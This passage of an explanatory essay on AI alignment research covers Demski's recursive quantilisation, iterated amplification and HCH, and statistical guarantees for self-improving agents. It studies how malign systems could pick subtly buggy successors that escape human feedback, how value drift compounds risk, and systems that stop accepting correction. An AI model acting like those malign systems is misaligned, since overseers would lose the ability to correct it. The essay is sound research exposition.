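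*Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay, concludes that a system should learn from people how they want to be modelled. The addict might endorse the second model, in which case the system should help them quit. People may not endorse the model that predicts them best, so a system might use one model for planning and another for deciding what people want.

If Steiner is right, V depends on how people choose to describe themselves, so the error U − V has no definite value until they settle on a description. A plan could be overrated under one reasonable description and not under another. This makes Goodhart's law a less hopeless problem in one respect, because the system no longer has to match a single exact utility function that nobody can observe. But it still has to learn which descriptions people endorse, and what counts as endorsing one, so the regress remains.

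Steiner had also asked Demski what a system gains by looking for a stable end point of this learning if it has to start out well-intentioned anyway. Demski agreed that stability isn't enough, because a harmful set of values can be stable too, and said that the end point should result from careful, humanlike deliberation.

### The programme since 2020

By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski had begun to doubt that quantilisers were the right starting point. An essay in February 2021 returned to the language example, and other researchers published a review of the programme that June.

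Demski later developed the idea of process-level feedback without quantilisers, starting from logical induction. In this theory of reasoning from MIRI, simple programs called traders bet on whether claims are true, and the market prices serve as beliefs. Under what Demski calls complete feedback, people can add any trader to the market. This includes a trader that works out what another trader will do and bets against it, so people can oppose a way of thinking as well as a conclusion. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people can only adjust rewards and observations. Demski argues that such partial feedback always leaves some unwanted hypotheses it can't rule out, including ones that use predictions to influence the world.

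Complete feedback lets people reject those hypotheses, but they still have to recognise them. Demski has also continued to argue that people should judge a thought by the whole chain of reasoning that produced it. The easy way to do this is to add a separate overseer, but then nobody oversees it. Another researcher thought this problem was easier than it sounded and that a couple of people working part-time might solve it in a few years. One possibility was a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts. Nobody appears to have built a system that meets all nine criteria.

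*Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, presented related ideas drawn from the study of human societies. It proposed "normatively competent" agents, which can work out what a community does and doesn't accept. It also proposed training models to justify their behaviour in debate, and setting up juries. Demski also describes norms as the outcome of negotiation between people, but would have a single learner work them out. The talk gives more of that work to institutions, which people can argue with and change without retraining a model.

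## Recursive quantilisation

A quantiliser needs a utility function U, a base distribution B and a fraction q, and people can get all three wrong. Demski proposed recursive quantilisation, in which the system learns all three. Quantilisers make the choices at every step, so that no part of the learning searches too hard. Demski has described three versions of the idea and found serious problems with each.

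### The first sketch

Demski started with the base distribution. If a utility function is roughly right about ordinary plans, there is probably some distribution of plans on which people could trust it, even if nobody knows which one. A system could use feedback to search for that distribution, but the search can fail by finding one that only looks safe. So the system quantilises the search, which requires a base distribution over distributions. It has to learn this distribution too, which requires another quantilised search, and so on.

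At first the system knows little about which distributions are safe, so it barely optimises and mostly asks people questions, choosing those that would settle the most important doubts. To keep the number of levels manageable, it learns one base distribution for all of them, a general idea of which ways of doing things don't seem suspicious. The table shows what people would have to judge if the system were the AI tutor from the previous section.

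| Level | What the quantiliser picks | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An explanation | Whether it is a good explanation |
| 1 | A distribution of explanations | Whether U scores the explanations in it correctly |
| 2 | A distribution of such distributions | Whether the level-1 learning method judges the distributions in it correctly |

Demski expected people to have great difficulty even at these low levels. To judge a distribution, they would have to look at typical and unusual members, make sure that these represent the rest, and check that the code that generates it isn't pursuing a goal of its own. The work also grows quickly. If finding a rare flaw in one distribution takes 30,000 inspections, as in the running example, checking 30,000 distributions in the same way would take 900 million.

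### One object for every level

*Learning Normativity* turns the sketch into a formal model. It avoids an infinite stack of separate learners by using one kind of object, a bundle, at every level. (Demski's name for it is UTAA, short for "unified type for all arguments".) A bundle contains

- an output, such as an explanation for a student
- a utility function U that scores bundles
- a base distribution B over bundles
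- a fraction q.

In practice, a bundle would be a program or neural network that can produce these four things, because a table of scores for every possible bundle would be far too large to store.

A quantiliser takes three bundles and returns one:

1. Take U from the first bundle, B from the second and q from the third.
2. Rank the bundles in B by U.
3. Pick one at random from the top fraction q.

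Each of the three inputs can come from an earlier quantiliser with three inputs of its own, so the process forms a tree. A tree with ten levels of quantilisers needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 starting bundles. The user sees only the final bundle's output.

If the tree is deep enough, adding another level should make no difference. Demski therefore looks for a stationary distribution, meaning a distribution D such that if the quantiliser receives three bundles drawn independently from D, the bundle it returns also has distribution D.

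Finding a stationary distribution isn't enough. Suppose every bundle is either honest or flattering, each kind's utility function scores its own kind higher, q is always 0.5, and every base distribution is half honest and half flattering. Then the new bundle is always the same kind as the bundle that supplied U. Every mixture of the two kinds is therefore stationary, so if 90% of bundles start out honest, the share stays at 90%.

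The result changes if one kind of bundle has a biased base distribution. If the base distributions of flattering bundles contain only flattering bundles, the new bundle is honest only when the bundles supplying U and B are both honest, so an honest share of p becomes p². If instead the base distributions of honest bundles contain only honest bundles, the new bundle is honest whenever either supplier is.

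| Level | Honest share, all base distributions mixed | Flattering bundles propose only their own kind | Honest bundles propose only their own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 90% | 43% | 99.999999% |
| 5 | 90% | 3% | nearly 100% |

A process that starts with 90% honest bundles can end with almost none or almost 100%, and both end points are equally stable. People therefore need a way to steer the process towards a good end point.

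### From feedback to starting distributions

People can't easily list the stationary distributions, but they can describe starting distributions, which supply the bundles at the bottom of the tree. A starting distribution leads to a stationary one if the tree converges. It might never converge, so Demski suggests a technical fix, such as limiting the length of programs. Every stationary distribution can be reached, because the tree can start from it.

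The system gives each possible starting distribution a probability and learns as follows:

1. Run a large tree many times from each starting distribution to see which bundles it produces.
2. Translate people's feedback into a judgement of bundles. For example, an objection to an explanation counts against every bundle that outputs it.
3. Lower the probability of starting distributions that tend to produce the rejected bundles.

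Suppose two starting distributions are equally likely, and a teacher rejects all flattering explanations. One distribution leads to such explanations 2% of the time and the other 40%. After this feedback, the first distribution has a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.60), or 62%.

The same method handles feedback at other levels. A teacher's criticism of a scoring rule counts against bundles whose utility function uses that rule. Recordings of human teachers count in favour of bundles whose base distribution predicts the recordings well. People can also say how one bundle's utility function should score another bundle's base distribution or utility function. If utility functions can take source code as input, people can train them to give low scores to suspicious programs.

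Keeping a probability for each starting bundle instead of each starting distribution would be simpler, but it loses information. Demski explains why with a coin and an XOR gate, which returns 1 if two flips differ and 0 if they match. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the gate returns 1 with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. A single flip has a 50% chance of heads, as with a fair coin, but two flips always match, so the gate always returns 0. With a fair coin, it would return 1 half the time.

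Bundles behave like this because each quantiliser combines several independent draws. When flattering bundles propose only other flattering bundles, starting with an equal mix of honest and flattering bundles leads to almost no honest ones. If there is instead a 50% chance that all the starting bundles are honest, the chance of an honest result stays at 50% at every level.

### Fixed meanings and vanishing bundles

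Demski soon found two defects in this model. One is that the rule for translating feedback never changes. If students sometimes click "too hard" when they are tired, the tutor may learn to account for this when it plans a lesson. But the system still translates every click into the same judgement of bundles as before, so what it learns about people doesn't improve how it interprets their feedback.

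The other defect is at the bottom of the tree, where malign starting bundles could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs. After a few levels, the bugs remain but the original bundles no longer appear in the distribution that people are judging, so feedback against those bundles has no effect. People could criticise the starting distribution directly, but no selection process chose the bundles in it. Such feedback would remove the bundles that people happened to find, without teaching the system which kinds of selection to avoid.

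The one remedy Demski offered within this model was to start only from distributions that are already stationary. Any malign bundle would then be present at every level, so an objection to it would also count against whatever selects it. But the obvious way to find a stationary distribution is to run the tree, which would also run any malign code in it.

In a 2021 review, Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman raised a similar worry about any system with one level that accepts feedback about itself. The outcome would depend heavily on the system's starting beliefs, and different systems of this kind might never reach the same conclusions. The honest and flattering bundles illustrate this in the case where every starting mixture is its own end point. The reviewers also wanted clearer definitions of "process", "feedback" and "learning" before anyone added more levels of them.

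### Systems that judge each other

*Recursive Quantilizers II* replaces bundles with question-answering systems. Such a system can answer ordinary questions as well as "how should we score question-answering systems?" and "which distribution of systems is safe to select from?"

People supply the first utility function and the first base distribution, and a quantiliser selects systems from it. At the next stage, the process draws two of the selected systems independently, takes a utility function from one and a base distribution from the other, and quantilises again. This repeats until another stage changes nothing. Demski either keeps q fixed or takes it from a third system.

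Judges from independent branches of the tree score each system, so they may spot mistakes that it would miss. The first stage takes feedback literally, but later stages can reinterpret it, which deals with the problem of fixed meanings. Malign systems also have to pass the people's utility function before they can choose successors, though this helps only if the function can detect them.

People would therefore need to train it on several kinds of data. Human answers to questions would give the systems most of their general knowledge about the world. People would also label the code or neural networks of many systems as acceptable or bad, and mark bad steps in records of systems at work. Demski suggests including toy examples of bad behaviour as well as real ones from training.

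The ideal tree is far too large to run. Each selection depends on two systems, so a tree with 20 stages after the first needs 2²⁰ of them, more than a million. The practical version alternates selection with distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate an expensive process:

1. Quantilise the people's base distribution using their utility function.
2. Train a model to generate systems like the selected ones.
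3. Draw two systems from this model, ask one for a utility function and the other for a base distribution, and quantilise.
4. Train a new model on the results and repeat from step 3.

Each stage then needs only two draws from the latest model, plus the candidates it has to score. Demski expects this to reach the same end point as the ideal tree if distillation is perfect. Real distillation makes errors, and a model that is accurate on average could still produce rare disasters too often, as with any trained quantiliser.

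The outcome also depends on how much people have taught the system before it starts improving itself. Demski expects repeated selection to produce nonsense if the system has had very little feedback. With a moderate amount, it might produce nonsense, a good system or a capable but malign one. With enough, it should produce a good system every time. Since people can't supply all the feedback at the start, Demski recommends few rounds of selection early on and plenty of new feedback between them. Nobody knows how to tell when a system has gone through so many rounds that it will no longer accept correction.

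### HCH and iterated amplification

The revised model's structure is based on HCH, an ideal Paul Christiano proposed, and on iterated amplification, his method for training a model to approximate HCH.

In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a person called Hugh can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh could consult the same machine. The simulated Hugh can therefore consult another simulated Hugh, and so on. Christiano proposed this arrangement, called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), as the best available precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement.

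Hugh gains nothing by passing every question on unchanged, but he can split up hard ones. To prove a theorem, Hugh might work out that three smaller results would be enough to prove it and ask the machine to prove each one. The simulated Hughs can split these up further. A commenter asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That would be about 1.1 billion days of work in total. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

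Like a tree of quantilisers, HCH can have bad stable solutions. For example, the definition would be satisfied if the machine gave every Hugh the same answer, and that answer was so persuasive that each Hugh repeated it. Christiano accepts that ruling out such solutions takes separate work. Demski mentions giving each question a limited budget for further questions, or building in a chance of stopping at every level. Both methods make the tree end, so an answer can't be supported only by itself.

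Nobody can simulate HCH exactly, so Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, train a model X to approximate it. A person splits a question into parts, several copies of X answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. X learns to imitate the result. As X improves, the person and the copies can answer harder questions, and X learns from those answers too. To save the person's time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

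Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One task was to find where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of a permutation. This is easy to split because asking about 32 applications twice gives the answer for 64. X learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments didn't test whether people can split realistic questions this well.

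Recursive quantilisation follows the same cycle but replaces the person who splits questions with a quantiliser that selects better systems.

| | Iterated amplification | Recursive quantilisation |
|---|---|---|
| How answers improve | A person coordinates copies of a model | A quantiliser selects systems that other systems score highly |
| What limits the improvement | How well people can split questions and combine answers | What the systems learn to approve of, starting from human feedback |
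| Where the goal comes from | The person's decisions at every stage | Utility functions that change at every stage |

Having a person at every stage may make iterated amplification safer. HCH also doesn't have to search for high scores at all. But the person would need rules about what not to do, such as running an unrestricted search through a large set of programs, and nobody has a full list of these rules.

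HCH is also limited to reasoning that people can follow. A powerful model might use concepts that no person has, or contain information that people can't train it to report. Christiano calls this information "inaccessible". GPT-3, for example, may have had some information about what the writer of a sentence was really thinking, but nobody could reliably extract it. Recursive quantilisation trains its systems on large amounts of data, so they could use such information once they had learned, through reasoning that people approve of, that using it was safe. Demski argues that if even this process can't approve of using some piece of information, no robustly aligned method can. The argument assumes that repeated selection will find every improvement that people's standards would support, and nobody has shown that it does.

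Some readers thought good advice to the person in HCH would achieve the same thing. Demski doubted this and argued that people who noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons would have no systematic way to correct it. One reader replied that HCH could correct its own mistakes if the tree were deep enough and each person had enough time.

### How the risk adds up

A single quantiliser multiplies the risk in its base distribution by at most 1/q. Suppose one system in a million in the people's base distribution is catastrophic, and q = 0.1. The first selection can raise this to one in 100,000. If every later base distribution is as risky as the systems that proposed it, the second selection can raise the risk to one in 10,000. By the sixth, the upper limit on the risk reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer offers any protection. A commenter compared this to evolution, where organisms change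 little in one generation but almost without limit over many.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a good system might propose a base distribution as safe as the original. But each selection after the first depends on two systems, and Demski warns that a bad enough utility function or base distribution will spoil the result whatever the other is like. Let c be the risk in a safe base distribution and r_n the risk after n selections. Then

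r_(n+1) ≤ 2r_n + c/q,

which gives r_n ≤ (2ⁿ − 1) · c/q. The risk would grow much more slowly if one good system could make up for a bad one. The inherited risk would then be about r_n² instead of 2r_n.

| Selections | Base distributions as risky as their proposers | Good systems propose safe base distributions | A good system can also make up for a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
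| 3 | 0.1% | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.06% | 0.001% |
| 10 | no limit | 1% | 0.001% |
| 17 | no limit | no limit | 0.001% |

Demski drew the two systems independently so that one could catch the other's mistakes. A second system that can't do this only adds another way to fail.

Iterated amplification has the same difficulty. If a model fails 1% of the time and ten copies each do an essential part of a task, the whole task fails about 10% of the time. Christiano proposes having three copies discuss the options and vote. If two good copies can always outvote a bad one, a failure rate of ε falls to about 3ε². A round that multiplies the failure rate by ten and then takes a vote reduces a rate of 0.1% to 0.03% but raises a rate of 1% to 2.8%, so the remedy works only if the initial failure rate is low enough. Good copies must also be able to agree on one of many acceptable answers, and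 the bad copy can't be much cleverer than the others.

Voting could also help recursive quantilisation, but nobody seems to have worked out how. One researcher set out to study whether iterated amplification needs such a step in practice, then left the field in 2020.

Demski also thought that improving the utility functions and base distributions at each stage might limit the total risk, since each stage should then add less risk than the one before. For example, if the first stage adds a risk of one in 100,000 and each later stage adds half as much as the previous one, the total never exceeds one in 50,000. But Demski couldn't see how to prove that the improvements would reduce the risk by enough.

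### Drift and rival values

In an ordinary quantiliser, a random choice from a safe base distribution is usually mediocre at worst, but in a recursive one a mediocre choice can do lasting damage. A stage that happens to pick a slightly worse utility function will select slightly worse systems, which will propose worse utility functions in turn, a process Demski calls value drift.

The process corrects itself only within what Demski calls a basin of attraction, where every base distribution contains a reasonable share of good systems and every utility function is good enough to identify them. For example, honesty spreads if honest bundles propose only honest bundles and even flattering bundles propose some honest ones. But if flattering bundles propose only flattering ones, any that are present at the start eventually take over. The people's base distribution has to put the process inside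 the right basin almost every time.

There are probably many wrong basins. A system that values flattery, or something stranger, can be as consistent as one that values good teaching, and just as reliable at choosing successors that share its values. Demski argues that such systems are likely more common in the base distribution than the few that fit people's feedback very well.

Suppose one system in a million fits the feedback well enough, and for each of these there are 100 consistent systems with other values. To find a good system, q has to be about one in a million. The risk c is then one in 10,000, so the quantiliser's limit of c/q is 100. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit guarantees nothing. The utility function may still reject the systems with other values, since they fit the feedback badly, but then safety depends on the utility function being right, an assumption quantilisers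 were meant to avoid.

Alternatively, people could supply a base distribution in which good systems are already common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that iterated amplification may need a starting system so capable and well-intentioned that anyone able to build it would already have solved the alignment problem. Demski accepts that the same might be true of recursive quantilisation.

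### Searching only nearby

In comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suggested several repairs. One is to start with a system people already trust and sample only systems close to it. The quantiliser then only has to improve the current system, rather than find a good one among all possible systems, and the base distribution is safe as long as small changes are rarely catastrophic.

"Close" is hard to define. A small change to a neural network's weights might reverse what it values. People could instead compare systems by their answers, but a single changed answer can also reverse what a system values. For example, a new tutor might score today's explanations exactly as the old one did but prefer successors that flatter students. Comparing the successors' answers would catch this, but a system could delay the change by another generation. People would then have to compare that generation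 too, and each extra comparison makes it harder to sample nearby systems.

This repair also requires the starting system to have the same form as the systems it will produce, such as a large neural network. Under the original plan, people could write the first utility function and base distribution as ordinary code, which would be easier to check.

### Accepting only improvements

Another fix is to require each new system to beat the current one, and to stop when this can no longer be done safely. Demski suggests requiring improvement on several measures at once, such as the quality of a system's answers, the safety of its reasoning, and the quality of the utility functions and base distributions it proposes.

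A stricter requirement means the quantiliser needs a smaller q. If a nearby system has a one in ten chance of improving on each of these four measures, independently, it has only a one in 10,000 chance of improving on all of them. Finding such a system takes a q of about 0.0001, which could multiply the risk by 10,000. The requirement is useful mainly because it makes the process stop early.

Demski also considers requiring each system to have half the previous one's risk of catastrophe. But the current system has to estimate that risk, and selecting for a low estimate favours systems whose risk it has underestimated, which is the optimiser's curse again. A single bad estimate could lead it to accept a catastrophic system.

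Researchers have since proved guarantees for a simpler version of this repair. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, start from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. They replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. If the kth test has an error probability of at most α_k, and these probabilities add up to at most δ, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. One suitable choice is

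α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

With δ = 5%, the first three tests may use error probabilities of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the total stays within 5% however many tests follow. Later tests are stricter but still passable. For a change that improves the average score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 9,500 paired trials are enough for a 90% chance of passing the first test, and about 20,000 for the same chance of passing the hundredth.

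In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably harmful, so that fewer good changes fail the test. They had AI agents improve their own prompts, tools and working methods on question-answering and programming tasks. When agents kept every change that raised their score on a validation set, 45.6% of the accepted changes actually made performance worse. The new method, TRUST, reduced this to 2.8%. Limiting the share of bad changes is reasonable if each lowers the score by a few points, but much less reasonable if a single one could be catastrophic.

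Recursive quantilisation gives up the assumptions behind both guarantees. Both guarantees assume a fixed score, and Wu and colleagues also require that no change can alter the code that runs the tests. In Demski's scheme, the utility function changes at every stage, and people can give feedback on every part of the system, including the part that judges.

Testing also provides little evidence about very rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a system fails catastrophically less than once in a million trials, people would need about three million trials without a catastrophe, and they would have to recognise one if it happened.

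### What a proof would need

To prove that recursive quantilisation is safe, someone would have to establish several things:

1. A definition of catastrophe that stays the same when the utility function changes.
2. A limit on the risk in the people's base distribution.
3. A proof that good systems select good successors, with chances of failure that add up to a small total over all stages.
4. A way for good systems to correct bad ones, or a limit on the number of stages.
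5. A limit on distillation errors that covers rare disasters as well as average accuracy.

The third is probably the hardest. Whether a new utility function is better depends on the true utility, V, which the system can't observe. The system can only evaluate the new function using the previous one, whose mistakes the new one is supposed to correct. A proof would have to show that an imperfect evaluator can reliably recognise a better one. This is more plausible in some areas than others, since people often recognise writing that is clearer than their own, but it doesn't hold in general.

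Even such a proof wouldn't settle all of Demski's doubts about using quantilisers. Each stage builds a new idea of good reasoning from the previous stage's principles, and nothing ensures that the stages are consistent with each other. Someone who could predict the changes might offer the system a series of bets that each looked fair at the time but were certain to lose it money overall. A quantiliser also returns a single system, although a group of specialists might model the world better. And the scheme treats optimisation as central, which makes it harder to see how a system should update its beliefs.

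Nobody appears to have implemented any version of recursive quantilisation, even on toy problems. Demski's *Pointing at Normativity* lists ten posts on the research programme, and no later post in the list has quantilisers in its title.
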